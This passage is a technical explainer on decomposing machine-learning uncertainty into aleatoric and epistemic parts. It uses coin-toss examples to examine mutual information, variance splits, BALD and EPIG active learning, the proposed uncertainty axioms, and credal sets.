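AU changes a good deal in this table, although learning is supposed to leave it unchanged. At the start, it is the average entropy of all possible coins. Entropy ranges from 0 bits for a coin that always lands the same way to 1 bit for a fair coin. The average rises after ten heads and ten tails, which make heavily biased coins very improbable, and falls after ten heads in a row, which make a fair coin improbable. Before tossing, the learner can't predict whether AU will rise or fall. Its average over all possible sequences, weighted by the learner's probabilities, is still 0.72 bits after any number of tosses, so any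 fall in TU that the learner expects is a fall in EU.

With more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta, and the formula has one term for each class. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) applied the formula to networks that output the parameters of a Dirichlet, so a single network gives all three quantities in one pass.

### From experiments to active learning

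Statisticians used this mathematics to choose experiments long before anyone used it to measure a neural network's epistemic uncertainty. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, drew on Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much an experiment is expected to reveal about an unknown quantity θ. The measure is the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs about θ before the experiment, minus their expected entropy afterwards. In some of the problems Lindley considered, the aim was to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2011), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, explain that in the analogy with Shannon's work, θ is the signal and the data are the output of a noisy channel.

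The measure is an average over possible results, so a particular result can leave the experimenter less certain than before. For example, someone might be 99% sure that a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and give the remaining 1% to the possibility that it lands heads 1% of the time. These beliefs have an entropy of 0.08 bits. If the coin is tossed once and lands tails, the two possibilities become equally likely and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Since tails has a probability of only about 2%, the expected entropy after the toss is still lower than before.

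David MacKay applied information measures of this kind to active learning in 1992, but they were hard to compute for complicated models. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, found a way around this by using the symmetry of mutual information. In Lindley's form, a learner choosing among 1,000 unlabelled examples with ten possible labels each would have to update its posterior up to 10,000 times, once for each example and label, and then measure the entropy of beliefs about a large number of parameters. For some models the number of parameters is infinite and that entropy is not well defined. Houlsby and colleagues instead computed

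BALD(x) = H[p̄(y | x)] − Σ_θ w(θ) H[p(y | x, θ)],

which needs only the current posterior and entropies over the ten labels. The name stands for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. The score is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual candidates are confident, which can happen only if they disagree. The rule is to request a label for the example with the highest score.

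An older rule, maximum entropy sampling, uses only the first term of BALD. That is enough when the noise is the same at every input, because the second term is then constant and doesn't affect the ranking. In classification the noise usually varies, and Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which the older rule kept selecting inputs to label near the boundary between classes or in very noisy regions.

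Houlsby and colleagues described the two terms as separating uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the observation. Around 2017, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani began calling these terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric", as did Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg and colleagues started from the uncertainty of a prediction, split it, and then showed that the epistemic part was the quantity that active learning seeks to maximise.

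They tested the split on artificial data whose noise they controlled. In one task, the outcome followed a wave with noise that varied along it, and the 750 training points lay mostly in three clusters. Estimated epistemic uncertainty (EU) was highest in the gaps between clusters, where data were scarce, while total uncertainty (TU) did not pick out those regions. They then used each measure to choose further points to label over 150 rounds. Choosing by EU gave better predictions on test data, with an average log-likelihood of −1.79 compared with −1.92 for TU (higher is better). In a second task, the outcome could follow either of two curves, and the scores were almost equal, −2.04 for EU and −2.06 for TU, because both measures were high in the same places. These were small problems with one input, but the split helped in the task where noise and scarcity of data occurred in different places.

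### The variance version

When the outcome is a number, such as a distance or a temperature, many researchers split the variance instead. Let candidate θ predict a mean μ(θ) and a variance σ²(θ), and let m be the weighted average of the means. If θ is right, the expected squared distance of the outcome from m is σ²(θ) + (μ(θ) − m)². Averaging over the candidates gives the law of total variance:

Var(y) = average of σ²(θ) + variance of μ(θ).

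The average noise variance is AU and the variance of the means is EU. If two networks estimate the distance to a wall as 9 metres and 11 metres, each with a noise variance of 1 square metre, then AU and EU are both 1 and TU is 2. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots when squared units are inconvenient, but the roots of AU and EU don't sum to the root of TU. In this example, they are 1 metre each, and the root of TU is about 1.4 metres.

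Entropy and variance can divide the same forecast's uncertainty differently. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, a candidate that gives probability p has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Using variance, the ensemble with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an AU of 0.09 and an EU of 0.16, out of a total of 0.25. The epistemic share is 64%, compared with 53% using entropy. Whether most of a model's uncertainty is epistemic may therefore depend on the measure.

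Variance also misses some disagreements completely. Suppose one candidate predicts −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another predicts 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the variance version gives an EU of zero. But they have no outcomes in common, so a single observation would show which is right, and if they start with equal weights, the mutual information is 1 bit. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) uses this weakness to argue for mutual information whenever an outcome may cluster around several values.

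The entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the units and can be negative. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, it is about −1.3 bits, and converting to centimetres adds 6.6 bits. TU and AU both change by that amount, so the difference between them, EU, stays the same, but AU as a share of the total has no meaning. Entropy is also harder to compute, because there is no simple formula for the entropy of an average of several normal distributions. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) write in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the basic sampling method converges slowly. For most problems, a thousand times more computation reduces its mean squared error by a factor of 100 at best. Guilhoto and colleagues instead subtract an upper bound on the members' entropies from a lower bound on the entropy of the whole ensemble, which gives a number that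 can't exceed the true EU.

### Learning how noisy each input is

The variance version needs a noise variance for each candidate, and nobody labels training examples with how noisy they are. Kendall and Gal had their network predict two numbers for each pixel of an image, an estimate ŷ of the distance and a variance σ², and trained both with one loss:

loss = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ².

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that a normal distribution with mean ŷ and variance σ² assigns to the true value y. The first term penalises errors, but less when the predicted variance is large. The second penalises large variances, so the network can't minimise the loss just by predicting a large variance for every input. If the error is 2 metres, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 100 gives 2.32. The loss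 is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. The error on a new image is unknown, so the best the network can do is predict the average squared error over many similar training inputs.

In practice the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which avoids division by zero and keeps the variance positive. For classification, Kendall and Gal added normally distributed noise with a learned variance to the scores that the network turns into probabilities.

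To get both parts for a new image, they ran the network repeatedly with dropout and recorded a distance and a variance on each pass. The average of the variances estimates AU, and the variance of the distances estimates EU. Estimating AU alone takes almost no extra computation, because it needs only one pass. For EU they used 50 passes, which they report often makes a network like theirs about 50 times slower.

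Learning the noise also made the predictions more accurate. Dividing the squared error by the predicted variance reduces the influence of examples that the network has learned to treat as noisy, including mislabelled ones. On Make3D, a set of images with distances measured by laser, the average relative error fell from 0.167 to 0.149 when the network learned the noise, but only to 0.162 when it used repeated passes alone.

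The loss does not depend on why an error occurred. Suppose the data follow a curve with no noise, but the network can only fit a straight line. The loss is then lowest when the network predicts a positive variance wherever the line misses the curve. The network learns the size of its remaining errors, which matches the noise only if its average predictions are right.

### What the identity proves

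The entropy identity holds for any set of predictions and any weights that add up to one, even if the models are poor and the weights don't come from Bayes' rule. If ten networks all give 99% to the same wrong answer, the identity still holds, with an AU of 0.08 bits and an EU of zero. Depeweg and colleagues found that their results also depended on how they approximated the posterior. One setting of their method gave a split similar to that of a slower, more accurate method, but other settings did not.

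The split also depends on which unknowns the modeler includes in θ. Houlsby and colleagues allow for "nuisance parameters", which affect the outcome but don't interest the learner. Averaging over these before computing the entropies moves the uncertainty they cause from the second term of the identity to the first. Depeweg and colleagues make a similar choice for a network with uncertain weights and a random input that represents unobserved influences on the outcome. They hold only the weights fixed when computing AU, so the random input counts as noise. If they held it fixed too, EU would rise or stay the same, and TU would not change. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) accordingly call the split "a modeling convention".

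Under some conditions, the two terms provably behave as their labels imply. Guilhoto and colleagues prove that, as data accumulate, the mutual information falls to zero and the average entropy approaches the true entropy of the outcome. The proof assumes that the model can represent the data-generating process and that training finds the right parameters in the limit. A coin with a fixed bias and independent tosses meets both conditions. Someone using a neural network on photographs usually can't check either, and the theorem does not establish how close the two terms are to their limits after a given amount of data.

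Even when the guarantee applies, the next observation can reduce uncertainty about the one after it by less than the EU. The newcomer's EU of 0.5 bits is the average gain from learning exactly which coin it is. One toss moves the forecast to 75% or 25%, which lowers the uncertainty about the following toss only from 1 bit to 0.81. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat AU as an estimate, possibly inaccurate, of the uncertainty that unlimited data would leave, and EU as a similar estimate of the uncertainty it would remove. Wimmer and colleagues also accept the equations but dispute the labels, partly because the first row of the coin table gives a learner who has seen no tosses more than twice as much AU as EU.

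## Whether mutual information measures ignorance

Two learners each give the next toss of a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. One has a uniform belief, treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The other has a split belief, giving equal probability to the coin always landing heads and always landing tails. The entropy identity gives the uniform belief an EU of 0.28 bits and the split belief an EU of 1 bit. Yet the learner with the split belief has ruled out every bias but two, and so appears to know more about the coin.

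Wimmer and colleagues conclude from this case that mutual information measures "divergence or conflict" more than ignorance. Defenders of mutual information reply that the two remaining possibilities contradict each other completely, and that a single toss would show which is right. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), for example, treats mutual information as the disagreement between models and calls that disagreement a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

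### Six axioms

Wimmer and colleagues list six properties that they think any measure of uncertainty should have. Later papers call these properties axioms and number them differently, so they are easier to follow by name than by number.

| Axiom | Requirement | Entropy formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negativity | TU, AU and EU are never below zero | Met |
| Certainty | EU is zero when the learner is sure of one bias, and only then | Met |
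| Uniformity | TU and EU are highest for the uniform belief | Met for TU, not for EU |
| Spread | Spreading a belief out around the same mean raises TU and EU | Met for EU, but TU stays the same |
| Centring | Moving a belief towards even odds, without changing its shape, raises TU and AU | Met for TU, not always for AU |
| Location | Moving a belief, without changing its shape, leaves EU the same | Not met |

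The spread and centring axioms also have a weak form, which requires only that the quantities not fall. Hardly anyone would dispute the non-negativity and certainty axioms, but the other four are less obvious than they look.

### What a uniform belief assumes

The uniformity axiom comes from a rule, associated with Laplace, that someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should give them all the same probability. Bayesians often start from a uniform belief before they see any data. Wimmer and colleagues argue that all the uncertainty should be epistemic at that point, but the formulas classify 0.72 bits of it as aleatoric.

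But a uniform belief is already an opinion about the coin. It gives an 80% probability to a bias between 0.1 and 0.9, so the learner expects a fairly noisy coin. With more classes, the opinion becomes much stronger. Suppose an image classifier has 1,000 classes and treats every possible set of class probabilities as equally likely. TU is then 9.97 bits and EU is only 0.61 bits, about 6% of the total. EU is this small because the belief, though meant to represent knowing nothing, implies that most of the uncertainty is noise. Under it, the expected probability of the most likely class for any image is only about 0.75%, so the learner is almost sure that nobody could ever classify images reliably, however much they learned.

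The low EU is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that the uniform belief represents ignorance than to reject the formula. Wimmer and colleagues raise this doubt in their closing remarks, citing scholars who argue that a uniform distribution can't represent complete ignorance because it doesn't distinguish knowing nothing from knowing that all outcomes are equally probable. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes the uniformity axiom as "not without controversy". Four of the original paper's five authors, including Lisa Wimmer and Eyke Hüllermeier, also contributed to this later one.

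### The effect of spreading a belief

The uniformity axiom also conflicts with the spread axiom. We can turn the uniform belief into the split belief by replacing each possible coin of bias p with a coin that is two-headed with probability p and two-tailed with probability 1 − p. Each replacement keeps the average chance of heads at p, so it spreads the belief out without moving its mean.

The strict form of the spread axiom requires the split belief to have a higher EU than the uniform belief, and the uniformity axiom forbids this, so no measure of EU can satisfy both. With the weak form, a measure could satisfy both only by giving the two beliefs the same EU. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises the case against mutual information as two ideas: more spread should mean more uncertainty, and the uniform distribution should be the most uncertain. These ideas rank the two coins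 in opposite orders.

Mutual information increases when a belief spreads out around the same mean. Total uncertainty (TU) depends only on the mean, so it doesn't change. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the average entropy of the candidates, and it falls because the entropy curve bends downwards, an instance of Jensen's inequality. For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while coins with biases of 0.4 and 0.6 have about 0.97 bits each. Replacing the fair coin with those two, each equally likely, lowers AU by about 0.03 bits and raises epistemic uncertainty (EU), the mutual information, by the same amount.

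Wimmer and colleagues nevertheless state, as their Proposition 4, that mutual information violates the spread axiom. The example in their 2023 preprint compares a belief split equally between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 with the uniform belief. The mean changes from 0.7 to 0.5, so this isn't a spread around the same mean. EU also rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, rather than falling. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Sale and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to prove the opposite of Proposition 4.

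Other papers have repeated the mistake. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) cites the result as established. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) does the same, two years after the proof to the contrary.

The strict axiom fails for TU. Wimmer and colleagues find it strange that a learner with a uniform belief has the same TU as one who is certain that the coin is fair. A learner whose belief is uniform between 0.3 and 1 has a lower TU, 0.93 bits, than the one who is certain. These results are reasonable for a measure of uncertainty about the next toss, since knowing that a coin is fair doesn't help anyone predict the toss. They would be a serious fault if TU were supposed to measure how little someone knows about the coin.

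### Ignorance of the coin and of the next toss

ICLR Blogposts presents the split belief as a case in which one school of thought finds maximal EU and another finds almost none. It attributes the second answer to Wimmer and colleagues' axioms, on the grounds that only two models remain possible. The axioms don't imply that EU is almost zero here. None of them depends on the number of possible models, and the certainty axiom allows an EU of zero only if the learner is sure of a single bias. The idea that EU should fall as models are ruled out is still natural, but it needs a separate answer.

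One way to compare the two learners is by how much each expects to learn about the coin from a series of tosses. For one toss, this amount is the EU in the standard formula. For more tosses, it is the mutual information between the coin's bias and the whole series.

| Tosses | Uniform belief | Split belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 7 | 1.03 bits | 1 bit |
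| 100 | 2.74 bits | 1 bit |

The learner with the split belief learns everything about the coin's bias from the first toss. The learner with the uniform belief gains less information at first, but has gained more in total after seven tosses and could go on learning about the exact bias indefinitely. In this sense, the uniform belief does reflect more ignorance of the coin.

But most of what this learner doesn't know about the coin would be of little use for predicting a toss. Learning the exact bias would reduce the learner's uncertainty about the next toss from 1 bit to an average of 0.72, while the learner with the split belief would go from 1 bit to zero. The split belief should therefore have the higher EU if EU means the part of a forecast's uncertainty that knowledge of the coin would remove, but the uniform belief should have the higher EU if it means how much there is to learn about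 the coin. Machine learning papers usually define EU as the reducible part of the uncertainty in a prediction. Mutual information fits that definition well, but it is a poor measure of ignorance in the broader sense.

A third group of researchers measures EU by how much training data lies near an input. They could not rank the two learners without knowing what data each had seen. *Position* (2025) describes all three views and concludes that researchers have no concept of EU that they all agree on. The coin example supports that conclusion, but the choice between concepts isn't arbitrary, because someone deciding whether to toss once more wants a different number from someone planning a hundred tosses.

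### Where a belief lies

Under the location axiom, EU should depend on how widely a belief spreads, not on where it lies. Wimmer and colleagues compare two equally wide beliefs, one spread evenly between biases of 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.45 and 0.85. They report EU values of 0.04 and 0.08, which would mean that moving the belief doubled its EU, but direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits. In the first version of the paper, from 2022, the second belief lay between 0.6 and 1, where EU is about 0.068. So mutual information violates the axiom, but only slightly in the published example and more clearly near the ends of the scale.

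EU is higher near the ends because it is easier to tell coins apart there. Suppose somebody has to guess which of two equally likely coins they are holding and wants to be right at least 95% of the time. If the chances of heads are 80% and 100%, 11 tosses are enough, since a single tail rules out the second coin. If they are 40% and 60%, it takes around 65. Both pairs are 20 percentage points apart, but a toss gives more information about which coin it is in the first pair.

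Whether this is a defect depends on which differences matter. One analyst may be unsure whether a dam has a 0.1% or a 1% chance of failing this year, and another whether a coin has a 50% or a 50.9% chance of landing heads. The location axiom requires the same EU in both cases, but mutual information is more than 50 times higher for the dam. Someone who has promised a fixed payment if the event occurs might prefer the axiom, because the expected cost differs by the same amount in both cases. An engineer who wants to know whether the dam is ten times as dangerous as it should be would probably prefer mutual information.

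The centring axiom fails for a similar reason. Suppose a learner gives 80% probability to a coin having a bias of 0.35 and 20% to it having a bias of 0.95. Adding 0.02 to both biases moves the mean closer to one half, from 0.47 to 0.49, but AU falls slightly, from 0.805 to 0.799 bits. Entropy falls much more at the higher bias than it rises at the lower one, which outweighs the higher bias's lower probability. There seems to be little reason for AU to rise here just because the average forecast has moved towards 50%.

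### Whether the parts should add up

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether AU and EU should sum to TU. A learner with no data knows as little as possible, so they argue that ideal measures of EU and TU would both start at their maximum. If both measures have the same maximum, AU, the difference between them, must start at zero. AU would then have to rise as data came in, even though the real noise never changed. They suggest that subtracting EU from TU gives, at best, a lower bound on the real noise.

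The argument is valid, but it depends on the uniformity axiom. Its conclusion doesn't apply to mutual information, because mutual information starts at 0.28 bits instead of 1. Wimmer and colleagues write in their conference slides that additivity is "not possible for finite n" under the six axioms, where n is the number of observations. With the strict spread axiom, though, no measure of EU can satisfy all six, even if it isn't added to AU.

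Wimmer and colleagues are right that the formula does not add ignorance to the real noise. If the coin is fair, its real noise is 1 bit, and a learner with a uniform belief about its bias has an EU of 0.28 bits. The sum is 1.28 bits, more than the maximum TU for a coin. If the coin has two heads, the real noise is zero and the sum is only 0.28 bits. The identity holds because it uses the learner's own estimate of the noise, which is 0.72 bits in both cases. A learner who is uncertain about the coin is also uncertain about how noisy it is, and Wimmer and colleagues would prefer a range for AU to a single average.

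In their 2024 paper, Sale and colleagues defend adding AU and EU to get TU by defining all three as expected losses. TU is the lowest loss a learner can expect when forecasting from their present beliefs. AU is the loss they can expect if they first learn the right probabilities. EU is the difference, so AU and EU add up to TU by definition. This answers the objection about addition, but it makes AU an estimate that changes with the learner's beliefs, so it is still a mistake to read AU as a fixed property of the data.

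The statistician Cornelia Gruber and colleagues reach a similar objection from linear regression. As ICLR Blogposts reports, they examined the formula for a prediction interval and concluded that nobody can split the total additively, even in so simple a model. If the standard deviation σ of the noise is known, a 95% interval extends

1.96 × σ × √(1 + h)

on either side of the prediction, where h measures how poorly the data determine the line at that input. With σ = 1 and h = 0.44, this is 2.35. Noise alone would give 1.96 and uncertainty about the line alone would give 1.30, which add up to 3.26.

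The interval widths in the regression example don't add, but the variances do (1 + 0.44 = 1.44), as the law of total variance requires. The two parts are not independent, however. The variance due to uncertainty about the line is hσ², so doubling the noise variance also doubles the epistemic part, even with the same inputs. If the analyst has to estimate σ too, ignorance about the noise widens the whole interval by increasing the multiplier, for example from 1.96 to 2.26 when the estimate has nine degrees of freedom.

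### Other measures

Several research groups, many of them including Hüllermeier, have proposed replacements for mutual information. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and apply the variance split to it, so EU for a class is the variance of its probability. Adding the values for all classes gives the overall uncertainties, but the separate values can also be useful. For one scan from a cancer patient, both kinds of uncertainty were low for melanoma and high for lung cancer and lymphoma. Sale and colleagues suggest that a hospital could then ask an expert to label more examples of only those last two diseases.

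Variance satisfies the location and centring axioms but, like mutual information, ranks the split belief above the uniform one. The variance of the chance of heads is 1/4 for the split belief and 1/12 for the uniform belief. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives the variance of each class probability under a uniform belief over K classes as (K − 1)/(K²(K + 1)). The variance is K + 1 times as large for a learner who is sure that one class is certain but has no idea which, so the ratio grows with the number of classes. Variance therefore avoids mutual information's violation of the location axiom but still violates the uniformity axiom, although Grünefeld and colleagues write that they adopt the variance version because it avoids the axiomatic violations of mutual information.

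*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* instead defines EU as the least work needed to turn the learner's belief into certainty about a single set of probabilities, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For a coin, this equals the average distance of the possible biases from their median. The belief between 0.3 and 0.7 and the one between 0.45 and 0.85 both have an EU of 0.1, as the location axiom requires. The paper rewrites the uniformity axiom so that, among beliefs with no AU, the split belief has the highest EU, and it acknowledges that this departs from Wimmer and colleagues' view.

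The aleatoric and epistemic distances don't sum to the total. For a belief spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, total and aleatoric uncertainty are both 0.2, yet epistemic uncertainty is 0.1. The measures guarantee only that neither part exceeds the total. That may be enough to compare inputs, but not to report what share of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, place entropy and variance in a single family of measures, each based on a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest in expectation when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Each rule gives its own version of the expected losses that Sale and colleagues use to define TU, AU and EU. The logarithmic loss gives entropy and mutual information, and squared error gives variance. The zero-one loss depends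 only on whether the most likely class is correct. If one candidate gives heads a probability of 0.6 and another gives 0.9, the zero-one EU is zero because both predict heads, while the mutual information is 0.09 bits.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that no measure in the family is best for every task. They also point out that, for any strictly proper rule, EU never falls when a belief spreads out around the same mean. The same holds for the zero-one loss. Choosing a different loss therefore changes the gap between the two learners, but no measure in the family can rank the uniform belief above the split one.

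| Measure of EU | Uniform belief | Split belief |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Variance of the chance of heads | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Distance to certainty about one bias | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Zero-one loss | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Average divergence between pairs of candidates | 0.72 bits | Infinite |
| Half the width of the credal set | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The infinite value comes from a proposal by Kajetan Schweighofer and colleagues to compare candidates with each other instead of with their average. A forecaster who is certain of heads has an infinite logarithmic loss if the coin always lands tails. Sale, Bengs and colleagues object that a measure with no upper limit is hard to interpret.

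For numerical outcomes, *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) builds measures from the smallest region that holds a chosen share of the probability. These measures satisfy a similar list of axioms, but they satisfy the spread axiom only in its weak form. Practitioners can try several of these approaches in the Python package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which provides measures based on entropy, variance, distance and set size.

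### Sets without weights

The last row of the table is the same for both learners because it drops the weights. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a learner considers possible, without any claim about which are more likely. Researchers usually require the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. A convex set that contains "always heads" and "always tails" must contain every bias in between. The uniform and split beliefs therefore both become the whole range from 0 to 1, so the dispute about which has the higher EU no longer arises.

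*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) defines EU as half the greatest distance between any two distributions in the set. If distance means the difference in the chance of heads, EU is 1/2 for the full range and 0.2 for any range of width 0.4, wherever it lies. AU is a range, so a learner who knows nothing about a coin can say only that its noise is between 0 and 1 bit, which is close to what Wimmer and colleagues wanted.

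Learning is harder with sets. If a learner allows every possible starting belief, the set includes certainty that the bias is 0.3 and certainty that it is 0.7, which no number of tosses can change, so the range of forecasts never narrows. The modeller therefore has to leave out the beliefs that respond least to data. The set could contain only Beta distributions with the weight of two imagined tosses, split in any way between heads and tails. Forecasts then range from 0 to 1 at the start and from 0.45 to 0.55 after ten heads and ten tails. EU starts at its maximum and shrinks with data, as the critics of mutual information think it should, but how fast it shrinks depends on the number of imagined tosses. With ten instead of two, forecasts after the same data would still range from 0.33 to 0.67.

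Researchers also disagree about how to measure a credal set. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) checks several measures against a different list of six axioms. The difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set fails one axiom, and the volume of the set fails another. The generalised Hartley measure, which extends the idea of counting how many outcomes remain possible, meets all six.

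Dropping the weights also discards information that an ensemble might provide. Suppose 99 networks put the chance of a tumour at 0.5 and one puts it at 0.9. Half the width of the set is 0.2, the same as if the networks were split evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. The mutual information is about 0.005 bits in the first case and 0.15 bits in the second. A hospital that wants to guard against the worst plausible case may prefer the width, since the single network could be right. But if the hospital has to choose which of thousands of scans to send to an expert, using the width will waste much of the expert's time, because one badly trained network can dominate it.

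## Which data would reduce epistemic uncertainty

Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Researchers still use this definition. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter comparing how physicists and machine learning researchers use the terms, links epistemic uncertainty to doubt about a model's parameters, which more training data would reduce. But mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, depends only on the learner's current beliefs, so it may not match the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove.

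### Several quantities under two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use each of the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" for several different quantities. These quantities can differ widely, even for a coin flip. Suppose a learner starts with a uniform belief about the bias of a fair coin and sees it land heads once. The learner now gives heads a 67% probability on the next flip, so total uncertainty (TU) is 0.92 bits.

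| Quantity | Usual name | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the candidate coins | AU | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the forecast after unlimited tosses | AU | 1 |
| Entropy of the process that produces the tosses | AU | 1 |
| Mutual information between the next toss and the bias | EU | 0.20 |
| Fall in the forecast's entropy after unlimited tosses | EU | −0.08 |
| Entropy of the learner's belief about the bias | EU | −0.28 |

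The long-run fall is negative because the learner is now too confident of heads, so more tosses will make it less certain. The last figure can be negative because the bias is continuous. The second and third rows agree only because the learner's model allows for a fair coin. If the model allowed only biases of 0.7 and 0.9, the learner would eventually settle on 0.7, and the forecast's entropy would be 0.88 bits instead of 1.

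Bickford Smith and colleagues instead define uncertainty as the loss someone expects from the action that looks best under their present beliefs. Sale and colleagues also use expected losses, but Bickford Smith and colleagues let the decision determine which loss to use. For example, suppose a doctor assigns a loss of 1 to treating a healthy person and a loss of 9 to leaving a sick person untreated. If one patient has a 10% chance of being sick, treating and not treating both have an expected loss of 0.9. If a second patient has a 50% chance, treating is the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.5. The first patient's case is more uncertain by this measure, although its entropy is lower (0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for the second). A test that settled the diagnosis would also reduce the expected loss more for the first patient.

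Reducible uncertainty is the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after collecting more data. To calculate it, we need a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting the data. The learning method need not be Bayesian, so the definition also covers ordinary neural networks. Even with unlimited data, the result depends on the policy unless strict conditions hold, such as exact Bayesian updating, a model that can represent the truth, and samples from all over the input space. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of data would reduce uncertainty.

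### Why mutual information can still guide data collection

If further data would eventually single out one model, mutual information is the estimate of the long-run fall in entropy that minimises the learner's expected squared error. It can still be far off. For a uniform belief about a coin's bias, the estimate is 0.28 bits, but the actual fall can be anything from zero to 1 bit, and it is less than 0.19 bits for half of all possible biases.

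Bickford Smith and colleagues measured this error for a fair coin and for a normal distribution, with between 1 and 1,000 observations. The estimates were poor when the learner had few observations and improved with more. Until a learner has a good estimate of the coin's probability of heads, it can't accurately simulate future tosses, so it can't accurately predict what it will learn from them.

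Mutual information still works well in active learning, where using it to choose labels is called BALD. In some of the experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues reviewed, total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty, but choosing labels by mutual information produced more accurate models. They suggest this is because the choice of the next label depends on what the model would learn from that one label, and much less on the long run.

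Mutual information also estimates how much one observation will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, and it did this more accurately in Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments. The estimate is exactly right for a coin toss when the belief about the coin's bias is uniform. One toss lowers the entropy of that belief by 0.28 bits whether it lands heads or tails, so the true bias makes no difference. The researchers do not claim that the short-run estimate is always better.

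However, learning about parameters may not improve the predictions that matter. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. Suppose the goal is to predict a smooth function for inputs between 0 and 1, but the labels come from inputs far from that range and far from each other. Each label gives new information about the function at its own input. With more labels and greater distances between them, the total information about the function grows without limit, while the information about its values between 0 and 1 falls to zero. BALD can favour such inputs, and in one of the paper's experiments it produced less accurate models when it had a larger pool to choose from.

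They propose choosing which candidate to label by its expected predictive information gain (EPIG), the mutual information between the candidate's label and the label of a target input, meaning one like those the model will face. EPIG is zero only if no possible label for the candidate would change the target prediction. For the newcomer's coin at the start of the report, one toss has a BALD score of 0.5 bits but an EPIG of 0.19 bits. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) points out that maximising EPIG is the same as minimising the EU that remains at the target input, measured as the mutual information between the parameters and the target label. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to pretrained models that make predictions from tables of examples.

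### A bit that training data cannot remove

Every available training example can have an EPIG of zero while epistemic uncertainty at the target remains high. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two input regions and a hidden bit. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips regardless of the hidden bit. The target is in the other region, where the label equals the hidden bit.

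An example with two coins has the same structure. The left coin is fair. The right coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and the left coin gives no clue as to which. A learner sees only tosses of the left coin and has to forecast a toss of the right one.

Any particular sequence of n tosses of the left coin has probability (1/2)ⁿ, whichever kind of coin the right one is, so by Bayes' rule the two possibilities keep their probabilities of 1/2. The forecast for the right coin stays at 50%, and TU stays at 1 bit. Someone who knew which kind the right coin was could predict its toss with certainty, so AU is zero and EU is 1 bit for every n. A single toss of the right coin reduces EU to zero.

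Young uses this case to prove that two common commitments are inconsistent:

- **The measure:** EU is the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown model.
- **The definition:** EU is the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data.

The whole bit is epistemic according to the measure, but it can't be epistemic by definition, because more training data never reduces it. If all uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, the bit must then be aleatoric, but the measured aleatoric uncertainty is zero. No classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition in every case.

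Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce epistemic uncertainty about an unknown that affects outcomes outside the training data but none inside it. For example, a drug trial might enrol only adults, while the drug's effect on children depends on an enzyme that makes no difference in adults. Enrolling more adults would not reduce the uncertainty about its effect on children.

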